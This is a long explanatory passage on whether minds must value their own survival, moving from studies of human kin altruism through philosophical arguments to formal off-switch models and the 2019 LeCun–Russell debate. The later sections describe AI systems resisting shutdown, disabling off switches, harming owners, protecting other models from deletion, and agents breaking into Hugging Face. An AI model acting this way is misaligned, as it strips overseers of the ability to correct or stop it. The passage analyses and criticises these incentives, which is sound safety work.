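People may share with relatives for reasons other than concern for kin. Allen-Arave, Gurven and Hill (2008) studied Ache people living on a reservation in Paraguay. In *Reciprocal altruism, rather than kin selection, maintains nepotistic food transfers*, they argue that relatives there share food because they live close by, know one another well and return the favour.

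### How people recognise their kin

Nobody can see another person's genes, so a mechanism that favours kin has to use signs of kinship. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed two for siblings. An older child can watch their mother care for a new baby, which among our ancestors almost guaranteed that the baby was a brother or sister. A younger child can't have seen the older one's infancy and has to rely on a weaker sign, the number of years the two have lived together. Lieberman and her colleagues predicted that years together would matter mainly when the stronger sign was missing.

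In a test of altruism, 154 students reported on 287 siblings, counting the favours they had done for each one in the past month and rating their willingness to donate a kidney. Among students who had not seen their mother with the sibling as a baby, generosity rose with years of living together, with a correlation of 0.41 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among those who had, the correlation was close to zero, because generosity was high however long they had lived together. About 14 to 18 years of living together produced the same level of generosity as seeing one's mother with the baby. Disgust at the thought of incest followed a similar pattern, although years of living together should have little to do with both this disgust and willingness to donate a kidney, except as a cue to kinship.

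Lieberman and colleagues say that these cues outweigh what people know when the two conflict, but the study's evidence for this is weaker. Their best evidence is that students were more generous to older step-siblings and adoptive siblings the longer they had lived with them, though this finding rests on 22 sibling pairs. In the larger group of younger siblings, students' beliefs about relatedness predicted generosity even after the researchers controlled for years together, while years together fell just short of statistical significance once they controlled for belief. The researchers also inferred the stronger cue instead of observing it. They counted it as present when a student had lived with the sibling from birth and was certain that they shared a mother, so the measure already includes a belief about kinship.

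Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, looked for the same pattern in six samples from the United States, Belgium, Argentina and Dominica. Villagers in Dominica said how willing they would be to give a sibling half their interview fee or serve part of the sibling's jail sentence. In all six samples, years together mattered mainly when the stronger cue was absent, although the difference was only marginally significant in Argentina. The Argentine students answered a single question about helping and averaged 8.57 out of 9, which left little variation to explain. The replication isn't fully independent, since Lieberman was also on this team and one of the Californian samples closely resembles the 2007 one in size, age and measures.

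In these samples, actual relatedness also predicted generosity, separately from the cues. Levy and Lo, by contrast, found no significant effect of years together once they controlled for relatedness, but they did not separate people who had seen their mother with the baby from people who had not. People probably use both early experience and what they have learned about who their relatives are. The effect of relatedness may also reflect other cues, such as facial resemblance.

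### Growing up together without shared genes

Biologists can separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing by moving newborn animals between nests. Sznycer and colleagues describe such experiments on Belding's ground squirrels. Squirrels raised together were equally peaceful towards each other as adults, whether or not they were related. Sisters raised apart were less aggressive towards each other than unrelated females were, so the squirrels also have a second cue for recognizing kin, apparently smell.

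Researchers may not assign unrelated children to grow up together, but some societies have raised children this way for their own reasons. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children of the same age used to live together in communal houses, and as adults they seldom married one another. In Taiwan, some families adopted baby girls as future wives for their sons. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who had grown up apart. Kibbutz peers are also unusually generous to one another. The evidence about attraction is disputed. When the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people from kibbutzim, few recalled any sexual aversion to their peers.

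*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) reports that living together influenced relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness did. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell found that, among American families with children in first grade, couples who had adopted spent at least as much time and money on their children as couples raising their biological children. People who adopt are often well off and badly want a child, so they aren't a random sample of adults, but their devotion shows that parental love doesn't require shared genes. That love is a by-product of mechanisms that evolved for kin, yet an adoptive mother who learns about Hamilton's rule has no reason to think she has made a mistake.

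In *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976), the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued against explaining human kinship by genetic relatedness. He wrote that people organise kinship by cultural categories that do not match relatedness, and that adoption is common in many Pacific societies. He added that many peoples have no words for fractions, so they could hardly work out that a cousin's relatedness is 1/8. Richard Dawkins replied that people need not calculate relatedness to act in line with it, just as a snail grows a spiral shell without knowing any mathematics. The anthropologist Joan Silk pointed out in 1980 that adoptive parents in Oceania usually take in the children of close relatives.

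These replies answer the point about fractions and weaken the one about adoption, but Sahlins was right that culture partly shapes how people treat their kin. A child may learn to call a father's brother's sons "brothers" and to help them as brothers, even if they grew up in another village. McNamara and Henrich (2016), in *Kin and Kinship Psychology both influence cooperative coordination in Yasawa, Fiji*, conclude that genetic kinship and people's ways of thinking about kinship both affect cooperation. Teaching as well as early experience can therefore shape people's concern for kin, which makes that concern even less a simple matter of genetic relatedness.

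### The dispute over step-parents

If parental love responds to cues, an adult who joins a family after a child's infancy should on average love the child less. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson tested this with records of violence. In Canada between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers beat children under five to death at a rate of about 320 per million a year, compared with fewer than 3 per million for genetic fathers. Even at the higher rate, fewer than 1 in 1,000 young stepchildren were killed this way in any given year. Daly and Wilson argued that love restrains tired and angry parents, and that step-parents more often lack this restraint. They did not claim that killing stepchildren is an adaptation.

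Critics have disputed the size of the difference and its cause. In 2000 Hans Temrin and colleagues found no excess risk to stepchildren in Sweden. Daly and Wilson replied that the Swedish comparison had ignored age, even though most victims are very young and few very young children live with a step-parent. The philosopher David Buller argued that officials are quicker to record abuse when the suspect is not the genetic father. This probably happens, but it could explain a hundredfold gap by itself only if officials failed to record about 99 of every 100 fatal beatings by genetic fathers.

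Gavin Nobes and colleagues published a more damaging reassessment in 2019. Using newer British data, they put the risk to young stepchildren at about 16 times the risk to genetic children, and at about 6 times after they allowed for the fathers' ages. Young men are more violent, and stepfathers of small children tend to be young. They found no extra risk for stepchildren above the age of four. A sixfold difference is still large, but other differences between these men and families could explain it. Dutch researchers led by Marinus van IJzendoorn found more maltreatment in step-families but not in adoptive ones, so the absence of shared genes can't be the whole explanation.

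### Stories about the past

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of making up an adaptive story for every trait. If one story failed, they said, its author would invent another instead of asking whether the trait was an accident or a by-product. The sibling studies stand up to this criticism fairly well on their main result. Lieberman and her colleagues used their model to predict that years together matter mostly to the younger sibling, which no one would expect from a general theory of family warmth.

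Other findings are more open to criticism. Sznycer and colleagues asked whether seeing one's father with a newborn also increases generosity, as it might if children need to tell full siblings from half-siblings. They found no effect, but they had already argued that any effect should be weak because a man who cares for a baby may not be its genetic father. Since they had an evolutionary explanation for either outcome, the result could be only weak evidence against the theory.

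Kuba and Flegr (2025), in *The Evolutionary Roots of Familial Altruism*, studied the effect of uncertain paternity by having 9,128 people rate the kindness of their relatives. A mother's mother can be sure that a grandchild is hers, but a father's father is related through two uncertain links of paternity. As predicted, people rated maternal grandmothers as kinder than paternal grandfathers. The effects were small. Ratings differed by 0.15 standard deviations between relatives with no uncertain links and those with one, and by 0.08 between those with one and those with two.

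People also rated maternal grandfathers as kinder than fathers, although each has one uncertain genetic link to the child. Kuba and Flegr suggest that older men who no longer father children invest in grandchildren instead. They may be right, but this is the kind of added story that Gould and Lewontin criticized. The difference could also arise because grandfathers have fewer occasions to discipline a child. The ratings of step-relatives are better evidence for the theory because they varied little. If people simply expected grandmothers to be kind and grandfathers to be stern, the ratings of step-grandparents should have shown much the same differences.

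The philosopher Subrena Smith raised a more basic objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020). To explain a present-day mental mechanism as an adaptation, researchers must show that our ancestors had a matching mechanism, that selection favoured it for the function in question, and that the modern mechanism descends from it and has the same function for that reason. Smith calls this the matching problem. Minds leave no fossils, and people today could produce similar behaviour by a different mechanism, including a learned one. Smith concluded that evolutionary psychology can't meet these requirements.

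The anthropologist Edward Hagen replied that biologists routinely infer what an organ is for from how it works, without tracing its history step by step. They can tell that the heart is for pumping blood, for example, without examining an ancestral heart. This is a good answer where the structure is easy to observe, but it helps less with the internal "kinship index" that Lieberman and colleagues infer from questionnaires, since no one has found one in a brain.

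Smith's objection is therefore stronger against detailed models than against the broad claim that selection shaped kin concern. Mothers in many mammal species care for their young, and animals from hyenas to salmon can tell kin from non-kin. It would be strange if human parents had lost the inherited basis of this care and then rebuilt all of it from culture. The first step of the argument about designed minds depends only on the broad claim.

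### From people to other minds

None of these studies compares minds shaped by natural selection with minds that were not. All the participants had ancestors who survived and reproduced, so the experiments can show what changes the strength and direction of human motives, but not whether another process could produce similar ones. To learn whether a mind with a different history would value its own survival, researchers have to examine such minds or reason about them directly. The same applies to AI models that protect other models from deletion, since this behaviour has no obvious connection to growing up together.

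The human evidence undermines one assumption about designed minds, that a motive will keep matching what the process that produced it favoured. Selection favoured helping genetic relatives, but people also came to love adopted children and childhood companions. Similarly, an engineer who rewards a system for one thing could produce a system that wants something else that merely accompanied it.

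## Philosophical arguments about minds without self-concern

Experiments on people can't show whether a mind without self-concern is possible, so philosophers have tried to settle the question by argument. They ask whether being intelligent, or having any purposes, forces a mind to care about itself.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, which can serve any end. A good route planner, for example, works equally well for a trip to a wedding or a burglary. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. He gives the example of an AI that wants only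 to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. That goal does not include the AI's own survival, so if such an AI is possible, a capable mind without self-concern is possible too.

The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. Complex motives take up memory, so a very simple system could not hold them. A goal may also have to connect with an agent's decision-making, which takes computing power. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

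None of these exceptions makes self-concern necessary. A mind doesn't need memory to lack a goal. Like the mind that wanted to be stupid, a mind that wanted to be destroyed might not last, but one that is merely indifferent to its survival can last until something destroys it.

The thesis is also stronger than the argument about designed minds requires. Someone might doubt that a brilliant mind could care only about sand, but accept that it could care about music, science and other people without caring whether it lived. To show that the second kind of mind is impossible, a critic has to show that every capable mind must have self-concern.

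### The space of possible minds

People who find it hard to imagine a mind without self-concern may be generalising from too few examples. Bostrom quotes an illustration that Yudkowsky gave in 2008. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably never asked why a giant insect with a different evolutionary history would desire a human being. They treated the woman's attractiveness as a property that any creature would notice. People can similarly assume that survival would appeal to any mind.

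Yudkowsky also described a map of all possible minds. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces this idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Humans occupy a tiny dot on Yudkowsky's map. Each child inherits a mixture of two parents' genes, so complicated brain machinery works reliably only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. Bostrom adds that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us but had almost identical brains. An intelligent alien that had evolved would probably share some of our motives, such as avoiding injury and protecting its offspring, but an artificial mind need not share any of them.

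Yudkowsky supports the map with a calculation. Even if we count only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, there are about two to the power of a trillion of them. Each is a possible counterexample to a claim about every mind, and a possible example for a claim that at least one mind has some property. He concludes that almost any consistent property belongs to some possible mind.

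Even an infinite number of possible minds would not show that any of them lacks self-concern. There are infinitely many triangles on a flat surface, but none has angles that add up to 200 degrees, because of what a triangle is. Likewise, if self-concern followed from what a mind is, every possible mind would have it. Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds also equates minds with software, and some philosophers deny that software can be a mind. The map is a useful warning against treating human beings as typical, but it can't replace examining the reasons for thinking that self-concern is unavoidable.

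### Pleasure and pain

People seek pleasure and avoid pain. Yudkowsky often heard the objection that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain because nothing else would be rational. If so, every such mind would care about its own welfare, even if it didn't care about survival as such.

Yudkowsky replies that pain's basic function is feedback. When something in the mind leads to harm, pain makes that thing less likely to recur. In people, pain also signals damage and draws attention. Yudkowsky argues that a mind able to examine itself could do all this by reasoning.

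His example is an AI that is crossing a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. The AI works out that the distraction has delayed it. It lowers the priority of the mental processes that drew its attention away and raises the priority of those that were prompting it to look at the floor. If it has broken a toe, it keeps its weight off the fracture, because a worse break would make it harder to cross other rooms. It doesn't need to want pleasure or fear pain to do any of this. On this account, animals have built-in pain because they needed feedback long before any of them could reason about their own minds.

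A subtler form of the objection is that any system pursuing a goal needs something to register success, and may come to want that signal instead of the goal. A medical AI might start by wanting to cure patients and end up wanting only to raise its count of cures. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning the wirehead fallacy, after a person who stimulates the brain's pleasure centres through a wire. He asks why a mind that confused cures with the count would stop there, when it could also confuse the count with its belief about the count. He also points out that an agent choosing between futures judges them by its current goals. The medical AI would therefore see a future with an enormous count and no cured patients as a malfunction.

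The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued that we enjoy a friend's success because we already wanted the friend to succeed, so our own pleasure can't be the only thing we want.

These replies show that a mind could use feedback without making it a final goal, but not that every machine will work this way. Yudkowsky's AI is safe from the mistake because its goals refer to things in the world, and he lists wireheading among the ways an attempt to build a friendly AI could fail. But even a machine that wanted only a higher count would not necessarily have self-concern. It might not object to its own destruction, as long as the counter kept running without it.

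### Whether only living things have purposes

The philosopher Hans Jonas questioned whether a machine could have goals. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism lasts only by continually replacing its matter. It has to keep acting to exist, so things can go well or badly for it. Jonas held that purposes come from this need. If he was right, a brilliant planner with no stake in its own existence would have no goals at all, rather than unusual ones.

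Jonas applied this to the homing torpedo, which early writers on feedback and control had offered as an example of a purposeful machine. He replied that the torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one. The people who launched it want it to hit the ship, but whether it does makes no difference to the torpedo.

The philosopher Evan Thompson developed Jonas's view in *Mind in Life* (2007), drawing on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as a system that keeps producing its own parts. A bacterium swims towards sugar. A chemist can describe the sugar without mentioning the bacterium, but it is food only for something that needs it to stay alive. Thompson and others who ground the mind in the activity of living bodies call their approach enactivism. Di Paolo's doubts about whether language models can care about their existence come from the same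 tradition.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can drop the word "goal" without weakening their case much. Bostrom allows for a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. He thinks the thesis would still be true if people could build such a system to pursue any result they chose, just as a torpedo can sink a ship whether or not it has a purpose. Enactivists can answer that real intelligence depends on having needs, which would limit what such machines could do. This empirical claim gets harder to defend as machines without metabolisms take on more skilled work.

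Living things also give a reason to doubt that purposes must include self-concern. The octopus that stops eating while she guards her eggs is not preserving herself. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) imagines that human beings had evolved more like social insects. We might then feel an overwhelming urge to serve the community and regard our own survival as good only when it was useful to others. These people would have metabolisms, needs and purposes, but hardly any self-concern. Jonas may be right that a being must maintain itself to have purposes, but that does not mean it must value its own survival for its own sake.

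Like Di Paolo's, Jonas's view implies that machines without needs have no self-concern, and some researchers have responded by proposing machines with bodily needs.

### Whether intelligence discovers what to want

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is worth wanting and then want it. If its own survival were worth wanting, it would acquire self-concern through learning, without natural selection.

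Bostrom first cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On Hume's view, a mind could believe that its survival was valuable and do nothing about it. Bostrom adds that even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a mind might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might never acquire those beliefs despite being extremely intelligent.

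Bostrom also uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he suffers like anyone else when Tuesday comes. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man may still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there might be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, but a powerful machine might be unable to fully understand them.

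This reply assumes that skill at planning is separate from insight into values, but a critic could say that a single ability provides both. Street gives a reason to doubt this. People who reflect on their values always judge some of them by others, so reflection has to start from values they already hold. If this is true of all minds, a mind that at first valued only counting sand would have no premise that could lead it to self-concern, however well it reasoned.

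Even if every intelligent mind converged on the same values, those values might not include self-concern. Some of the philosophers who most firmly believe that we can discover moral truths through reason also think that reason counts against giving ourselves special weight.

### Does an evolutionary origin discredit self-concern?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it rational to pursue one's own good and equally rational to pursue the good of all. When the two conflicted, he found no rational way to choose between them. He called this the dualism of practical reason. Some philosophers now hope to resolve it by asking where each belief came from.

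Street began the recent debate with an argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She lists widespread judgments, such as that we have reason to do what promotes our survival and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. A creature with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack its young. Selection probably acted on simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than directly on these judgments, which require language and reflection. Those tendencies later shaped people's beliefs.

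Realists then have to explain how selection relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street argues, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If selection favoured ancestors who could perceive true values, it is unclear what the truth adds to the explanation. Valuing survival would have helped our ancestors survive whether or not survival was objectively valuable, just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street concludes that value depends on the valuer's attitudes. On her view, people can still have good reasons to protect themselves, but those reasons need not apply to a mind with different attitudes.

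*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) uses the evolutionary origin of self-concern to defend objective ethics. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that selection explains why we favour ourselves and our kin, and they take this to undermine the belief that we ought to. But selection should have worked against universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good counts equally, because people who followed it would have spent their resources on strangers. They infer that we know this principle through reason. They suggest that reasoning "comes as a package", meaning that the ability that helped our ancestors solve practical problems also lets us do advanced physics and grasp moral truths (quoted in Hauskeller, *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, 2015).

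Roger Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, answers that egoism, the view that only one's own good matters, is no easier to discredit than universal benevolence. He thinks evolution would produce neither, but something closer to altruism towards kin. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that selection would not favour pure egoism. They still think egoism has the more suspicious origin, because looking after oneself usually increases reproductive success and making sacrifices for strangers usually reduces it. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

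Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, raises a more serious problem. Universal benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good but doesn't specify what that good is. Singer's answer has always included freedom from suffering. Yet evolution explains our belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains our partiality to ourselves, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants.

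If an evolutionary origin discredits self-concern, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, which leaves benevolence with little to promote. Any defence of that belief seems to work for self-concern too. For example, Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering separately what follows if a value judgment is true and if it is false. As Kahane explains the idea, if pain really is bad, then selection has given us a true belief about it, even though it was not selecting for truth. Someone who thinks it is permissible to favour our own children can defend that belief in the same way.

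Kahane adds that the origin of a belief can remove our justification for holding it but can't show that it is false. People who discover that a cult brainwashed them into admiring its leader should stop trusting their admiration, even though the leader might happen to deserve it. Evolutionary arguments therefore can't prove that self-concern is a mistake.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, Bramble (2017) tries to defend the view that pain is bad by reversing the usual evolutionary explanation of why we hate it. He suggests that the earliest creatures capable of pain already hated it because it was bad for them, before injury caused pain, and that selection then favoured creatures in which injury happened to hurt, since they avoided injury. If Bramble is right, a designed mind that could feel pain might hate it even without an evolutionary history, which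 would give it at least some concern for its own welfare.

Bramble's main evidence is that pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that no arbitrary sensation would. But neurologists have described patients with brain damage who say they feel pain and do not mind it. These patients' reports suggest that people can feel pain without hating it, which makes it less likely that every creature in pain would recognise it as bad.

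Kahane's dilemma is hard to escape, and others have reached similar conclusions. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that evolution discredits either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither. Hauskeller objects that benevolence could be a by-product of reasoning without being true. He also thinks that people who want to survive can rationally put their own good first, even if it is not objectively true that they ought to.

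A better case against requiring self-concern does not depend on evolution. Crisp (2025), in an article that shares its title with the 2012 paper, now doubts that self-interest is rational. He imagines visiting two planets, one whose inhabitants will sacrifice something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish and give no weight to whose good is at stake. He finds the rationality of the wasteful beings more doubtful than that of the unselfish ones. He also suspects that there may be no lasting self beyond a series of experiences, in which case it is hard to say what an egoist should care about. Many philosophers would disagree, and Crisp thinks that disagreement among equals should make him suspend judgment.

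### Reasons and predictions

If self-concern is not rationally required, a mind without it is not making a mistake. We could not assume that such a mind was damaged or confused, or that it would start to value its own life once it thought clearly.

This conclusion is about what a mind has reason to want, not what any particular mind will want. A philosopher who rejects egoism will still jump out of the way of a bus. A machine could also value its own survival without justification, if its training happened to leave it with that motive. Singer and de Lazari-Radek adopt a distinction between normative and motivating reasons that explains why. A normative reason counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone wants to do it, whereas a motivating reason requires a desire. A machine could therefore have excellent normative reasons to be benevolent and no motive to act on them.

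Self-preserving behaviour is not necessarily evidence of self-concern either. Bostrom's sand counter would have no self-concern, but it might resist destruction so that it could finish counting, an instance of instrumental convergence.

### From a possible mind to one that people can make

None of the objections shows that a capable system must value its own survival for its own sake. Jonas's objection goes furthest, but he would say that a system without self-concern had no purposes, not that it was secretly selfish. Whether engineers could deliberately build a capable system without self-concern is a separate question. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

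Bostrom thinks simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than human values. If so, leaving out self-concern might be much easier than putting in care for people.

We can't predict which minds engineers will make from the size of the space of possible minds. Engineers don't choose minds at random, and they usually start from earlier designs. Just as people routinely type English sentences even though hardly any random string of letters is one, most of the minds people built might have self-concern even if nearly all possible minds lacked it.

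Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. If we know what its designers intended and have reason to trust their skill, we can predict its goals from their intentions. If they copied it from a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. If neither applies, we can look for instrumental goals that would serve many different final goals. Language models only partly fit these categories. Their developers have intentions for them, and although the models aren't copies of a brain, much of what they learn comes from the writing of people who wanted to live.

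## Mathematical models of self-preservation as a means

Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals may still be able to guess some of its instrumental ones. A person who wants to become a concert pianist and a person who wants to cure malaria both have a reason to stay alive. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, applied this reasoning to machines and concluded that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves from harm unless their makers took steps to prevent this behavior.

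Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. An unplugged robot plays no chess, so any plan that ends with someone unplugging it scores badly by that goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, and its chess goal gives it no reason not to. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that his nine-year-old nephew followed the argument easily, while members of his lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

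Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many different aims, but they don't have a drive to do it. An agent could likewise preserve itself because its other goals require it, without having any urge to survive.

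### A robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument in an often-repeated sentence: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise. There is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and if nobody does, it will certainly succeed. It can also disable its off switch before it sets out, at a cost of c in time and battery power. Its expected rewards are

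leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

disable the switch: 1 − c

A robot that maximises expected reward will disable the switch whenever c, the reward it loses by doing so, is below 0.1. If c is 0.03, the robot expects 0.97 with the switch disabled and 0.9 otherwise, so it disables the switch. If c is 0.2, it leaves the switch alone. c includes only what the reward function counts. If the method that loses the least reward is to lock the owner in a cupboard, and the reward function doesn't mention owners, c includes only the reward lost in the few seconds this takes.

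This robot has no self-concern and protects itself only while its survival serves its goal. Suppose a second robot is standing by to deliver the coffee if the first one stops. The first robot can then leave its switch alone and still expect a reward of 1, so disabling the switch would be wasted effort. Disabling it would also be wasted effort after the coffee has arrived, because there is no more reward to protect. Now suppose instead that the robot also values staying on for its own sake, by an amount of 0.5. This self-concern gives it a reason to protect itself even after the delivery, since a 10 percent risk of shutdown lowers its expected reward by 0.05, and it will give up to that much reward to remove the risk.

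Bostrom adds that software may have little reason to protect any one copy of itself, since another copy can carry on, but more reason to protect its goals. If someone reprograms the coffee robot to fetch tea, the robot keeps running but the coffee never comes, which is as bad as shutdown when judged by its current goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can be rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

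Designers can remove the incentive by changing s, the reward for being off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 + 0.1s, so disabling it is better only when c is below 0.1 × (1 − s). If s is 1, the robot does as well by stopping as by delivering the coffee, and it won't give up any reward to protect itself.

This balance holds, however, only while the reward for being off, s, matches what the robot expects from carrying on. If s is 1.2, the robot does best by switching itself off at once. Even when s is exactly 1, the robot will switch itself off if it learns that the coffee machine fails half the time, because carrying on is then worth only 0.5. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that keeps the two values equal automatically. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers the idea promising but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents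 still fail to be safe to shut down. One difficulty is that a robot that is indifferent to its off switch has no reason to put any effort into repairing the switch if it breaks.

### The 2019 debate

In September 2019, LeCun posted his essay with Zador on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a version of the coffee problem in which a person might switch the robot off and the robot has a button that switches off the person. He called it "a simple mathematical observation" that pressing the button is part of the best solution, however small the risk, and said that this requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

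LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can turn it off. The calculation above supports him, but this helps little if the owner wants to stop the robot before it arrives. Many useful jobs, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, never finish. Even a job with a clear end may leave something to do. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and keeps recounting them, since another check always makes success slightly more certain. If the coffee robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it delivered the wrong cup and could still fix the mistake, a 10 percent risk of shutdown lowers its chance of success by 0.001. That gives it a very weak incentive to resist, which almost any disadvantage of resisting would outweigh.

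LeCun's main reply was that nobody would be foolish enough to build a very powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards. He said designers would add terms to the objective that forbid harm, and would keep the ability to add more when something went wrong. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He is right that a safeguard would work in the coffee problem, because with a penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch, the machine has nothing to gain by disabling it.

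Zador doubted that killing people would be the best solution in any realistic setting, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not an answer anyone would naturally reach. He added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. This alarmed Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The risk of retaliation is a reason to expect less violence from a robot, but not a reason to expect it to obey.

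The two sides then argued about Facebook itself. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, when the bad effects became clear, and that people normally correct objectives this way. Russell answered that Facebook had given a system that reached billions of people the wrong objective in the first place. Both accounts were accurate. The episode is reassuring only if people will always have time to correct the next mistake, and a machine that resists correction would make that harder.

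Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, described the disagreement as one about risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance that people can fix badly chosen objectives, while Russell would not accept a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. He also worried that somebody might build a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, even if everyone else knew how to avoid it.

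LeCun also pointed out that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without further reference to the objective. This was a good reason for calm in 2019, but it is now out of date. Developers now connect language models to web browsers, computers and other tools and let them choose their own steps towards a goal.

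### Doing the work of a survival instinct

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the coffee robot in 2025 to answer people who expect AI to be harmless because it lacks evolved drives. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. It doesn't roll out in front of a truck, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. Fear helps humans do the work of avoiding trucks. The robot has to do the same work some other way, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes "from the work, not from the reason the work is done".

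The example of a robot avoiding a truck shows that a machine can look after itself without a survival instinct. It doesn't show that a machine would resist its owner. Everybody wants the robot to avoid the truck, so a designer has no reason to train this caution out of it. To conclude that the robot would also resist its owner, we have to assume that it treats an instruction to stop as an obstacle like the truck.

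In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature has drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that it tries to preserve. A digital system has a narrow target that applies in a particular context and involves no notion of a self. Writing for Human Progress, he adds that a machine willing to sacrifice everything for one cup of coffee would not be very intelligent in the ordinary sense. In his view, the argument for instrumental convergence seems inevitable only because we imagine the machine's target as one of our own drives.

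His main evidence is the chess program that accepts shutdown one move before checkmate, but Thornley's discussion of MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, suggests another explanation. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and could not stop them if it did, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down. The same is true of an ordinary chess engine, which makes its lack of resistance weak evidence about a system that knows about its off switch and can reach it.

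Boudry's remedy, an instruction to pursue the goal only while running, is also harder to express as a reward function than in words. Suppose a robot scores a point for each cup it delivers while running. It gets more points by running for longer, so it still has an incentive to avoid shutdown. His proposal to cut the reward to zero for any resistance works in the coffee problem, where leaving the switch alone gives 0.9 and disabling it would give nothing. In practice, though, the trainers have to recognise resistance whenever it occurs.

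A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents now keep goals for longer and longer, and cited the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents kept at their task long enough to get in, which doesn't fit well with Boudry's description of machine goals as myopic.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

When the Facebook debate took place in 2019, Alexander Turner was a doctoral student already trying to prove a result about instrumental convergence. On his website, TurnTrout, he later objected to the inference in the essay's subheading from the lack of an evolutionary history to the lack of a survival instinct. He also thought both sides had missed the right question, which was how likely seeking power is to be the best policy for an agent whose goal we don't know.

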